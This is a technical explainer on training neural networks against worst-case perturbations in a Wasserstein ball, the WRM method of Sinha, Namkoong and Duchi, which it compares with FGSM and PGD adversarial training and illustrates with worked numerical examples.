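# Training neural networks on worst-case perturbations from a Wasserstein ball around the data

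## Background: adversarial training and distances between data distributions

Training on worst-case perturbations from a Wasserstein ball is a method for making neural networks less sensitive to changes in their inputs. Before each parameter update, an algorithm moves the training data to positions where the network performs worse, and the update then uses the moved data. Many methods do this, but this one limits the average transport cost, a measure of how far the data moves, over the whole dataset, so some examples can move a long way while others stay where they are. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proposed the best-known version, WRM, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. The method draws on adversarial training, a machine learning technique, and on distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research and statistics. Its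 measure of cost comes from optimal transport.

### Ordinary training and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Write z = (x, y) for an input together with its correct label y. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the network does on that example. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Ideally one would minimise the expected loss over P0, the distribution from which examples come. Nobody has P0, only n examples drawn from it, so in practice one minimises the average loss on those:

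(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The standard algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which draws an example or a small batch, computes the gradient ∇θ ℓ(θ; z), the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − α ∇θ ℓ(θ; z), where α is the step size. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇x ℓ. This input gradient gives a direction in which changing the image increases the loss while the network is held fixed.

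Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) produces networks that do well on average but can fail on inputs very close to the ones they get right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. They took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the perturbation r of smallest Euclidean length that made the network assign that label to x + r. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and tuned the weight. For every network and every image they studied, they found a perturbation that a person could hardly see.

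Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues brought accuracy down to 0% using perturbations with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different architecture, or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the quirks of one training run probably don't explain the errors.

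Why should so small a change do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered that networks behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear score w·x with n weights of average magnitude m. Change every input coordinate by ε, each time in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the score moves by εmn. No single coordinate has changed by more than ε, yet the total effect grows with the number of coordinates, and images have a great many. The same reasoning yields a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs x by

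η = ε · sign(∇x ℓ(θ; (x, y)))

If the loss were exactly linear in x, no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε would raise it more. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (built from piecewise-linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the images perturbed this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on these examples. Their objective weighted the losses on the clean and perturbed images equally, and they regenerated the perturbations throughout training to suit the current parameters. The error rate on adversarial examples fell to 17.9%. When they trained control networks with random noise of the same maximum size, the error rates were still 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the improvement came from the choice of direction. However, they measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they used in training, and a stronger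 attack could well find weaknesses that this one misses.

### Pointwise adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated what such training is trying to achieve:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; (x + u, y)) ]

With the network held fixed, the maximisation inside the brackets finds, for each example x separately, the point within distance ε where the loss is highest. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the loss is low even at these points. Mądry and colleagues mostly measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ∞ norm, though the formula allows other distances. This form of adversarial training is pointwise in the sense that each example has its own region of the same size, and leaving one example unchanged does not allow the others to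 move further.

Attacks on a network are then attempts to solve the inner maximisation. The fast gradient sign method makes one step of size ε and stops. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller ones:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇x ℓ(θ; (x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))) )

Here Proj maps a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The search starts at x or at a random point nearby. After a fixed number of steps, the training algorithm uses the result in place of the training example and takes an ordinary gradient step on θ. If there are ten attack steps, each update needs ten input gradients in addition to the parameter gradient that ERM needs.

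The loss of a neural network is not a concave function of its input, so PGD can stop at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many distinct points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. If the true inner maximum is small enough, no permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify the input. The loss that PGD reaches is only a lower bound on that maximum, so a small value is evidence of robustness but not proof. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best MNIST network kept an accuracy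 of more than 89% and their CIFAR-10 network 46%.

### The cost of moving a distribution

Giving the adversary one budget for the whole dataset requires a measure of how far the altered dataset lies from the original, such as the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain this distance by treating two distributions as piles of sand and finding the way to move one pile into the shape of the other with the least effort.

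Two ingredients make this exact. The transport cost c(z, z0) is the price of moving one unit of probability mass from z0 to z. It is never negative, and staying put costs nothing. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution for a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z on its own has distribution P and Z′ on its own has distribution Q. It amounts to a transport plan, since it specifies how much mass goes from each origin to each destination. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost that any coupling achieves:

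W_c(P, Q) = inf over couplings of E[c(Z, Z′)]

Gao and Kleywegt (2016) note in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that finding the best coupling between distributions on finitely many points, such as datasets, is a classical linear programming problem. The variables are the amounts of probability moved from each point of the first distribution to each point of the second. The amounts leaving a point must add up to its probability under the first distribution, and the amounts arriving at a point must add up to its probability under the second.

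Suppose the data consist of two points on a line, at 0 and 10, each with half of the mass. The altered data are at 1 and 13, also with half of the mass each, and the cost is the squared distance. One plan moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, at an average cost of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The crossed plan moves 0 to 13 and 10 to 1, at an average cost of (169 + 81)/2 = 125. Any other plan is a mixture of these two, so the minimum average cost is 5.

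The distance W2 is the square root of this minimum, which makes it a length, here about 2.24. Sinha and colleagues instead limit the average cost itself, without the root. Both conventions occur in the literature, so it helps to use separate symbols, ρ for a radius in units of average cost and δ for a radius in units of distance. With squared-distance cost, ρ = δ², so the ball with ρ = 5 is the ball with δ ≈ 2.24.

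W∞ is based on the longest distance over which a coupling moves any mass, rather than the average distance. It is the smallest value of this longest distance over all couplings. In the example, W∞ is 3, because the point at 10 has to move to 13.

Other perturbations with an average transport cost of 5 show how the W2 and W∞ balls differ. One leaves the point at 0 alone and moves the point at 10 by about 3.16. Another splits off one hundredth of the total mass, moves it a distance of about 22.4, and leaves the rest in place. Both results lie within 2.24 of the original data in W2 but not in W∞, because a W∞ ball allows no mass to travel further than its radius. A W∞ ball therefore corresponds to pointwise training.

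Labels need separate treatment, because an adversary who could relabel a picture of a 3 as an 8 would raise the loss without touching the image. Sinha and colleagues rule this out through the cost:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = c_x(x, x′) if y = y′, and infinity if y ≠ y′

A plan that changes the label of any positive share of the mass then has infinite cost and exceeds any finite budget, so every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of 3s and 8s as the data. The same device can restrict the adversary to one region of an image by assigning infinite cost to changes anywhere else. The rule assumes that the original label is still correct after an image is moved. This is reasonable for changes too small to see but less so for large ones, because with enough budget an image of a 3 can become a clear 8 that is still labeled 3.

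### Optimising against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single data distribution of ERM with a set 𝒫 of candidates, and chooses the parameters that do best under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

Kuhn and colleagues place distributionally robust optimisation between two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under one distribution, which it assumes is known. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make its decisions too cautious. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the field's founding study, a 1958 analysis of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

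The solution depends on the choice of 𝒫. Scarf's set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, but very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Gao and Kleywegt point out that in the newsvendor problem, the worst-case demand takes just two values, and the resulting order performs badly under more plausible conditions. When data are available, it is more natural to include all distributions within some radius of the empirical distribution of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the empirical distribution and gives ERM, while a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two possible inputs gives classical robust optimisation.

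The main alternative to the Wasserstein distance is the family of f-divergences. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each point by averaging a convex function f of their ratio. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), where q is the reference distribution. It is infinite if p puts mass on a point where q has none. A KL ball around a dataset therefore contains only reweightings of the existing examples, so an adversary confined to it can give hard images more weight but cannot change their pixels.

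With the two points at 0 and 10, changing their weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a KL divergence of about 0.19, while moving both points by 0.001 makes the divergence infinite. Under the squared-distance transport cost, the reweighting is the larger change. It moves 0.3 of the mass a distance of 10, for a cost of 30, while the small shift has a cost of one millionth. If the two points had different labels, the reweighting would have infinite cost.

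Sets defined by KL or the χ²-divergence, with the data as reference, contain only distributions on the observed points. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) is too broad in attributing this restriction to f-divergence sets in general, because total variation and the Burg entropy (KL with its two arguments exchanged) allow some mass on new points unless one forbids it separately. But as Gao and Kleywegt observe of the Burg entropy, the amount of mass that may move depends only on the radius and not on how extreme the destination is, so an image of pure static is as accessible as an image with one faint pixel changed.

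Gao and Kleywegt use grey-scale histograms, which count how many pixels of an image have each of 256 brightness levels, to illustrate a problem with KL divergence. They compared a true image, a version of it with less contrast, and a third image too dark to show much detail. Measured from the low-contrast version, the KL divergence was 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image would also include the dark one. The Wasserstein distance W1, which uses plain distance as its cost, reversed the order, with 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one. They chose the example to show the problem, but its cause is general, since f-divergences, including KL, ignore how close one brightness level is to another.

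Wasserstein balls are useful in adversarial training because they contain distributions on inputs outside the original data. Sinha and colleagues note that this gives robustness to unseen data "in a sense". The qualification is fair, because distributions in a small ball can put substantial probability only on unseen inputs close to the observed ones, and the transport cost defines which inputs are close. Euclidean distance between pixel values is convenient, but it can be large for two images that look almost the same, such as a picture and a copy shifted by one pixel.

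That weakness motivated work that uses "Wasserstein ball" in a different sense. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, draw the ball around a single image and measure how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, so a radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the image's total brightness to move by one pixel. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, later found stronger attacks under the same kind of limit. In the method of Sinha and colleagues, the ball surrounds the distribution of examples, and probability mass moves from one whole image to another.

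## The training procedure, from Wasserstein ball to perturbed example

With a Wasserstein ball as the set of candidate distributions, distributionally robust optimisation becomes

minimise over θ: sup over P with W_c(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

Here P̂ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n, and ρ limits the average transport cost. WRM solves a modified version of this problem that uses a duality theorem to replace the search over distributions with a separate search for each training example.

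### Why the direct approach fails

A gradient step on θ would first require finding the worst distribution for the current θ, which Sinha and colleagues regard as intractable for deep networks when ρ is arbitrary. Part of the difficulty is that ρ limits the perturbations of all images jointly, so the right distance to move one image depends on how much loss the same movement would add elsewhere. In principle, an algorithm would have to move all 60,000 MNIST training images together before every update, whereas stochastic gradient descent works with a small batch. Even for a single image, the search can stop at a local maximum, as PGD can.

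Operations researchers had met the same obstacle with simpler losses. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, the best existing method searched over the positions and weights of a fixed number of points, since the worst case can be sought among distributions on that many points. This search is not convex, takes considerable computation and may end at the wrong answer. They proved that for W1 balls around the data, the worst expected loss is the optimal value of a finite convex program if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data. For some losses, such as a maximum of linear pieces, this program becomes linear with a suitable norm.

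A deep network's loss does not have that form. Other results turn the worst-case problem into ERM with an added regularisation term, but Sinha and colleagues point out that these cover only a limited class of convex losses and transport costs.

### Putting a price on transport

Suppose the adversary has no budget and instead pays a price γ for each unit of transport cost. Starting from an example z0, the best it can do is the robust surrogate

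φγ(θ; z0) = sup over z of [ ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0) ]

The surrogate is never smaller than the ordinary loss ℓ(θ; z0), because the adversary can stay at z0, where the transport cost is zero. A large γ discourages moves far from z0, while γ = 0 removes the penalty on distance and lets the adversary move to wherever the loss is highest. Changing the label has infinite transport cost, so the search varies only the input x and keeps y fixed.

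The duality theorem connects this price to the original budget. For every ρ > 0,

sup over P with W_c(P, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + (1/n) Σ φγ(θ; zᵢ) ]

The right-hand side replaces the unknown distribution on the left with one unknown number, γ, and n independent searches. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, emphasise that the only probability distribution on the right is the one at the centre of the ball, which is known and easy to sample from.

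Half of the theorem takes only a few lines. Choose any γ ≥ 0 and any transport plan with an average cost of at most ρ. If the plan moves some mass from zᵢ to z, the definition of the surrogate gives

ℓ(θ; z) ≤ φγ(θ; zᵢ) + γ c(z, zᵢ)

If we average over the whole plan, the expected loss after the move is at most the average surrogate plus γ times the average cost. The average cost is at most ρ, so the expected loss is at most the average surrogate plus γρ. This bound holds for every plan within the budget and every γ, so the right-hand side of the theorem is at least as large as the left.

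It remains to show that some γ makes the two sides equal. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this by treating the worst expected loss as a function L(ρ) of the radius. L is concave. To see why, take a worst distribution for radius ρ₁ and another for radius ρ₂, and mix them in equal parts. The mixture has an expected loss of exactly ½L(ρ₁) + ½L(ρ₂), and its transport cost is at most the average of ρ₁ and ρ₂. The worst loss at that average radius must be at least as high as the loss of the mixture. (If no distribution attains the worst case, nearly worst ones will do.)

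Because L is concave, for any ρ > 0 some line of slope γ touches L at ρ and is nowhere below it. The intercept of this line is the largest value of L(r) − γr over all radii r. This is the most an adversary can achieve if it may choose any radius but is penalized γ per unit of transport cost. Without a shared budget linking the examples, the adversary can choose the best perturbation for each one separately. The intercept is therefore the average surrogate, and since the line touches L at ρ, L(ρ) equals γρ plus the average surrogate. The slope γ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the radius grows.

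For a finite dataset, the problem can be split into separate searches without further justification. A general distribution requires a measurability condition, and Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds for all positive radii exactly when this condition does. They also give an example in which the formula fails at ρ = 0. All the data sit at 0, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. A ball of radius zero allows no movement, so its worst-case loss is 0, but any positive radius allows all the data to move off 0, which raises the worst-case loss to 1. The worst-case loss cannot jump like this when the loss is continuous and the data are images with bounded pixel values.

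The transport cost must also grow at least as fast as the loss. Otherwise the surrogate is infinite for every γ, and Blanchet and Murthy note that the worst-case loss is then infinite too, for any positive radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with all the data at 0, a loss of z² and distance as the transport cost. Moving a fraction ε/r of the mass to distance r has a transport cost of ε and gives an expected loss of εr, which grows without bound as r increases. With squared distance as the transport cost, the same loss has a finite worst case.

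In 2015, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn posted a version of the theorem for W1 balls around a dataset. In April 2016, Blanchet and Murthy published a more general version, for a wide class of transport costs and for balls around any distribution. Gao and Kleywegt, working independently, followed a few days later with a version for costs that are powers of a distance. They prove it by constructing a sequence of distributions inside the ball whose expected losses approach the value on the right-hand side. Sinha and colleagues take the theorem from Blanchet and Murthy and add a shorter proof for continuous, convex costs. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the theorem to an adversary with several transport budgets at once.

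### The shape of the worst distribution

The duality theorem also describes the worst-case distribution, if one exists. Blanchet and Murthy show that an optimal plan moves the mass at each point to a solution of that point's surrogate problem, with the penalty γ that minimises the right-hand side. If this γ is positive, the plan uses the whole budget. If it is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest. For a dataset of n examples, Gao and Kleywegt show that there is a worst-case distribution on at most n + 1 points. Each example moves as a whole, except that one may have to split between two positions to use the budget exactly.

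The split is easiest to see with a loss that is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, a case that Blanchet and Murthy treat at length. Suppose moving four correctly classified images across the decision boundary has transport costs of 1, 2, 4 and 9. With ρ = 1, the total budget is 4. The adversary does best by moving the images with the lowest costs first. The first two use 3, and the remaining 1 is enough to move a quarter of the third image's mass. The worst-case error rate is therefore 2.25 out of 4, or 56.25%. The corresponding multiplier is γ = 0.25. With this multiplier, moving an image increases the penalized objective only if its transport cost is below 4, so moving the third image leaves the objective unchanged. The formula gives the same worst-case error rate, since 0.25 × 1 + (0.75 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5625.

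### Fixing the penalty instead of the radius

The theorem alone does not make training easy, because the best γ depends on ρ, on the data and on the current θ. Sinha and colleagues choose γ in advance, keep it fixed, and give up choosing ρ. With γ constant, the term γρ has no influence on which θ is best, and the problem becomes

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ φγ(θ; zᵢ)

The objective has the same form as ERM, with the robust surrogate in place of the ordinary loss. Because it is an average over examples, stochastic gradient descent can work on one example or one small batch at a time. If two positions are equally good under the fixed penalty, the algorithm may use either, so the split described above is no longer needed.

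Choosing γ directly lets the user keep it large enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, which is the only range where the inner maximisation is easy. One could instead fix ρ and adjust γ during training, raising γ whenever the average transport cost exceeds ρ and lowering it whenever the cost falls below ρ. But a large ρ may then push γ down to values where no known method solves the inner maximisation reliably.

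### The algorithm, line by line

Before training, the user chooses γ, a step size α for the parameters and a step size s for the inner search. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, WRM then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a training example (x0, y).
2. Set x = x0, and apply the update x ← x + s [ ∇x ℓ(θ; (x, y)) − 2γ(x − x0) ] a fixed number of times.
3. Call the result x̂, and update the parameters by θ ← θ − α ∇θ ℓ(θ; (x̂, y)).

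Sinha and colleagues use 15 inner steps in their experiments. Their theory requires only an approximate maximiser, and they add a projection to step 3 for models whose parameters must stay in a given set.

The second step is gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the cost. At x0 the cost term has no slope, so the first move follows the gradient of the loss alone. As x moves away, the term −2γ(x − x0) pulls it back with a strength proportional to the distance. The two balance where

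x̂ − x0 = ∇x ℓ(θ; (x̂, y)) / (2γ)

The perturbation equals the input gradient of the loss at the perturbed point, divided by 2γ, so examples move farther where the loss is steeper. If the gradient at x0 is zero, the search never leaves x0, even if the loss is higher nearby.

Step 3 treats x̂ as an ordinary training input. This needs justification because x̂ depends on θ, so one might expect the correct gradient to include a term for how x̂ changes with θ.

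The envelope theorem, a standard result about how the maximum of a function responds to a parameter, shows that the extra term is zero. Write f(θ, z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0), and let z\*(θ) be the position that maximises f for a given θ. The surrogate is f(θ, z\*(θ)), and the chain rule gives

dφγ/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂z)(dz\*/dθ), evaluated at z = z\*(θ)

At a maximum inside the allowed region, ∂f/∂z = 0, so the second term vanishes. The transport cost does not depend on θ, so the first term is ∇θ ℓ(θ; z\*), which is the gradient WRM uses. Backpropagation therefore does not have to run through the 15 ascent steps that produced x̂.

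When two distant positions tie for the maximum, a small change in θ can make the maximiser jump from one to the other, and the surrogate may have a kink with no single gradient. Sinha and colleagues exclude such ties by assuming that f is strongly concave in z, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. The maximiser is then unique, and they show that it moves by at most a constant times the change in θ. Stopping the inner search early gives a slightly wrong gradient, but under their smoothness assumptions the error is at most a constant times the distance between x̂ and the true maximiser.

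Sinha and colleagues report that a simple TensorFlow implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. If each of the 15 input gradients took as long as the parameter gradient, the expected factor would be 16. The difference is probably due in part to the fact that an input gradient takes less computation than a full training step, since it does not require the gradients for the weights.

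### The achieved radius

Although WRM does not take ρ as an input, every trained model has a radius that one can compute afterwards. Let zᵢ\* be the perturbed version of example i. The achieved radius is the average cost of these perturbations:

ρ̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ c(zᵢ\*, zᵢ)

At this radius, the perturbed dataset is a worst distribution in the ball, and

worst expected loss over the ball of radius ρ̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ\*) = (1/n) Σ φγ(θ; zᵢ) + γρ̂(θ)

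The second equality follows from the definition of the surrogate, because the loss at zᵢ\* is the surrogate plus γ times the cost. The first holds because the perturbed dataset lies in the ball, so the worst loss over the ball is at least the average loss on that dataset. By the easy half of the duality theorem, the worst loss is also at most the average surrogate plus γρ̂(θ), which equals that average loss. So WRM's searches for a fixed γ also solve the original inner problem exactly at one radius, ρ̂(θ), which the calculation determines. Sinha and colleagues base their certificates on this identity. It depends on the inner searches finding the true maxima, since a search that stops at a lower peak underestimates the surrogate.

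The identity concerns a given θ, so it doesn't show that the θ WRM finds is the best choice for a ball of radius ρ̂(θ). Another θ, with a different γ, might have a lower worst-case loss at that radius, and training with a fixed γ never compares the two losses.

The achieved radius is useful for comparing WRM with methods that require a perturbation size from the start. Sinha and colleagues train WRM with a chosen γ and compute the achieved radius. They then use its square root, which is a distance, as the limit ε for the competing methods in their main comparisons.

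### A worked example with two data points

In this example, a one-parameter model outputs θz, its target is always 0, and its loss is ½(θz)². The parameter θ is 1, the transport cost is (z − z0)², and γ is 2. The data points are 0.3 and 3.

For a data point z0, the inner maximisation is

maximise over z: ½z² − 2(z − z0)²

The derivative is z − 4(z − z0), which is zero at z = 4z0/3. The second derivative is −3 everywhere, so this is the only maximum. The point at 0.3 moves to 0.4 and the point at 3 moves to 4.

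Gradient ascent finds these positions without the formula. With a step size of 0.1, the search that starts at 3 moves to 3.3, 3.51, and then 3.657, and each step removes 30% of the remaining distance to 4. After 15 steps it reaches 3.995.

| Quantity | Point at 0.3 | Point at 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the search | 0.4 | 4 | |
| Loss at the original position | 0.045 | 4.5 | 2.2725 |
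| Loss at the new position | 0.08 | 8 | 4.04 |
| Transport cost | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| Robust surrogate | 0.06 | 6 | 3.03 |
| Gradient in θ at the original position | 0.09 | 9 | 4.545 |
| Gradient in θ at the new position | 0.16 | 16 | 8.08 |

The achieved radius is 0.505, and almost all of it comes from the larger point. The average loss rises from 2.2725 to 4.04, and the latter equals the average surrogate (3.03) plus γρ (2 × 0.505 = 1.01).

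By the duality theorem, no other perturbation with an average squared distance of at most 0.505 raises the average loss above 4.04. If the adversary left the point at 0.3 alone and moved only the other point, that point could reach about 4.005, and the average loss would be about 4.032. Moving 0.3 to 0.4 as well therefore gives a higher loss. For ρ = 0.505, γ = 2 minimises the sum of γρ and the average surrogate. The sum is 4.04 at γ = 2, compared with about 4.17 at γ = 1.5 and about 4.24 at γ = 3.

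The parameter update uses the gradient θz², evaluated at the new positions. Its average over both points is 8.08, so with step size 0.01, θ falls from 1 to 1 − 0.0808 = 0.9192. Ordinary training would use the original positions, where the average gradient is 4.545, and θ would fall only to 0.9546.

Here the surrogate has an explicit formula, so we can check the envelope theorem directly. Substituting the maximiser for a general θ gives φγ(θ; z0) = 2θ²z0²/(4 − θ²). Its derivative in θ is 16θz0²/(4 − θ²)², which equals 16z0²/9 at θ = 1. For the two data points this gives 0.16 and 16, the same as the gradients in the table, even though this derivative includes the effect of θ on the perturbed points.

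After the update to θ = 0.9192, the loss is less steep, so keeping γ at 2 produces shorter perturbations and the achieved radius drops from 0.505 to about 0.326. Keeping the radius at 0.505 would require lowering γ to about 1.69.

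## How it differs from standard adversarial training

WRM and PGD training both update the parameters on perturbed examples, but they limit the perturbations differently. One can compare the two limits exactly because pointwise adversarial training is also a worst-case problem over a Wasserstein ball.

### Pointwise training as a W∞ problem

For any p ≥ 1, the distance W_p between two distributions is the p-th root of the lowest average of (distance moved)^p. A larger p makes long moves more expensive relative to short ones, and W∞ is the limiting case. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that for a fixed network and every p,

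E[ max over d(x̃, x) ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; (x̃, y)) ] ≤ sup over P with W_p(P, P̂) ≤ ε of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

with equality when p = ∞. The left side is the pointwise objective and the right side is the distributionally robust one, with the same distance d in both.

The proof treats the pointwise adversary, which moves each example to the worst point within ε, as a transport plan. Since no example moves further than ε, the average of (distance)^p is at most ε^p, so the moved dataset lies inside the W_p ball. The worst loss over the ball is therefore at least the loss on the moved dataset. When p = ∞, the two losses are equal, because every distribution in the W∞ ball comes from a plan that moves no mass further than ε, so each example's mass lands only at points the pointwise adversary could also have chosen for it.

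The duality theorem also gives pointwise adversarial training as a special case. If the transport cost is zero for moves up to ε and infinite for longer ones, the robust surrogate equals the highest loss within distance ε of the data point, whatever the value of γ, so training on it minimizes the worst-case loss around each point.

### A stronger adversary at the same radius

A W2 ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius, since a root mean square never exceeds the maximum. As the earlier examples showed, it also leaves room for some points to move further than the radius. Staib and Jegelka describe the W_p adversary as having one joint budget,

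(1/n) Σ d(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ)^p ≤ ε^p

This description doesn't allow one example's weight to be split between two positions. But if the loss has bounded slope, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

The two-point example from the previous section shows how much the joint budget can matter. The points are 0.3 and 3, the loss is ½z², and the average loss before movement is 2.27. WRM's achieved radius was ρ = 0.505, which corresponds to a distance of √0.505 = 0.711. The table gives the worst perturbation at this radius for three choices of p.

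| Limit on the adversary | Distance moved from 0.3 | Distance moved from 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ (pointwise) | 0.711 | 0.711 | 3.70 |
| W4 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3.80 |
| W2 (distributional) | 0.1 | 1 | 4.04 |

The pointwise adversary has the same limit ε at both points, even though the loss is ten times as steep at 3 as at 0.3. To reach an average loss of 4.04, it would need ε ≈ 0.85, a larger radius than WRM needs. So when Sinha and colleagues set the rival methods' ε to the radius WRM achieved, WRM still trains against the stronger adversary.

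Training against a stronger adversary may give a more robust network. By the inequality, a network's loss under pointwise attacks is no higher than its worst expected loss over the W2 ball of the same radius. Staib and Jegelka also argue that robustness can extend to unseen data. If the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training set, robustness over a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ implies robustness to pointwise attacks of size ε₂ on the true distribution.

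A network that minimises the worst loss over the W2 ball may not have the lowest loss under pointwise attacks. Pointwise training minimises that loss directly, so with perfect optimisation no other method can beat it on the training data at the ε it was trained with. In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiment, multi-step pointwise training did best, ahead of both WRM and their own distributional methods. They called this curious, but it is less surprising given that they tested with multi-step pointwise attacks. They suggest that distributional training may increase pointwise loss in order to counter a stronger adversary, or that their algorithms had not reached the optimum.

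### Which examples move furthest

Suppose the adversary has divided a squared-distance budget among the examples and considers moving a little of it from one example to another. Let gᵢ be the length of the input gradient of the loss at the current position of example i, and tᵢ the distance that the example has already moved. A further small step h raises the loss by gᵢh and the cost by 2tᵢh, so the loss gained per unit of cost is gᵢ/(2tᵢ). If this ratio is higher for one example than for another, the adversary gains by transferring budget. At the optimum all the ratios are therefore equal, and their common value is the penalty γ:

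tᵢ = gᵢ / (2γ)

This is the length of the WRM perturbation derived in the previous section. In the two-point example, the gradients at the final positions are 0.4 and 4, and with γ = 2 the distances are 0.1 and 1. The pointwise solution has ratios of about 0.71 and 2.61, so an adversary free to transfer budget would move it from the point with the smaller ratio to the point with the larger one.

For a cost equal to (distance)^p, by the same argument, tᵢ is proportional to gᵢ raised to the power 1/(p − 1). When p = 2, an example with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far. When p = 4, it moves about 2.15 times as far, and as p grows, the exponent approaches zero and the distances become equal. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule for small radii, where one can use the gradients at the original positions. For p =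 2, each example then moves δ times its gradient length divided by the root mean square of all the gradient lengths. Staib and Jegelka recorded how far each MNIST image moved during training for p = 2, 3, 4 and 7. As predicted, the distances clustered more tightly around the overall radius of 0.1 as p increased.

With cross-entropy, the examples with the largest input gradients are mostly those the network gets wrong. For two classes and a score that is linear in the input, with weight vector w, the input gradient has length (1 − a)‖w‖, where a is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In a dataset of three images with a = 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the worst-case perturbation for a small W2 radius δ moves the images by about 1.55δ, 0.78δ and 0.016δ. The first image, which the network confidently misclassifies, accounts for about 80% of the squared-distance budget.

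An attacker who wants to reduce accuracy gains nothing by perturbing an image that is already misclassified. Bai, Jiang and colleagues argue that such an attacker should leave misclassified images alone, move images near the decision boundary only slightly, and use more of the perturbation budget on correctly classified images further away. They therefore replace cross-entropy in the attack with a loss they call ReDLR. For a correctly classified image, the loss is minus the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by the gap between the highest and the third highest. For a misclassified image, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the attack uses none of the budget on it.

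Training aims to reduce the loss, including the large losses on misclassified images. But because WRM perturbs images further where the loss is steeper, it concentrates on hard examples, including any images with wrong labels. For the same reason, once a network confidently fits nearly all of its training data, most perturbations at a fixed γ will be very short. PGD's steps are equally long on flat and steep parts of the loss, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component (or rescales the gradient, in the Euclidean version).

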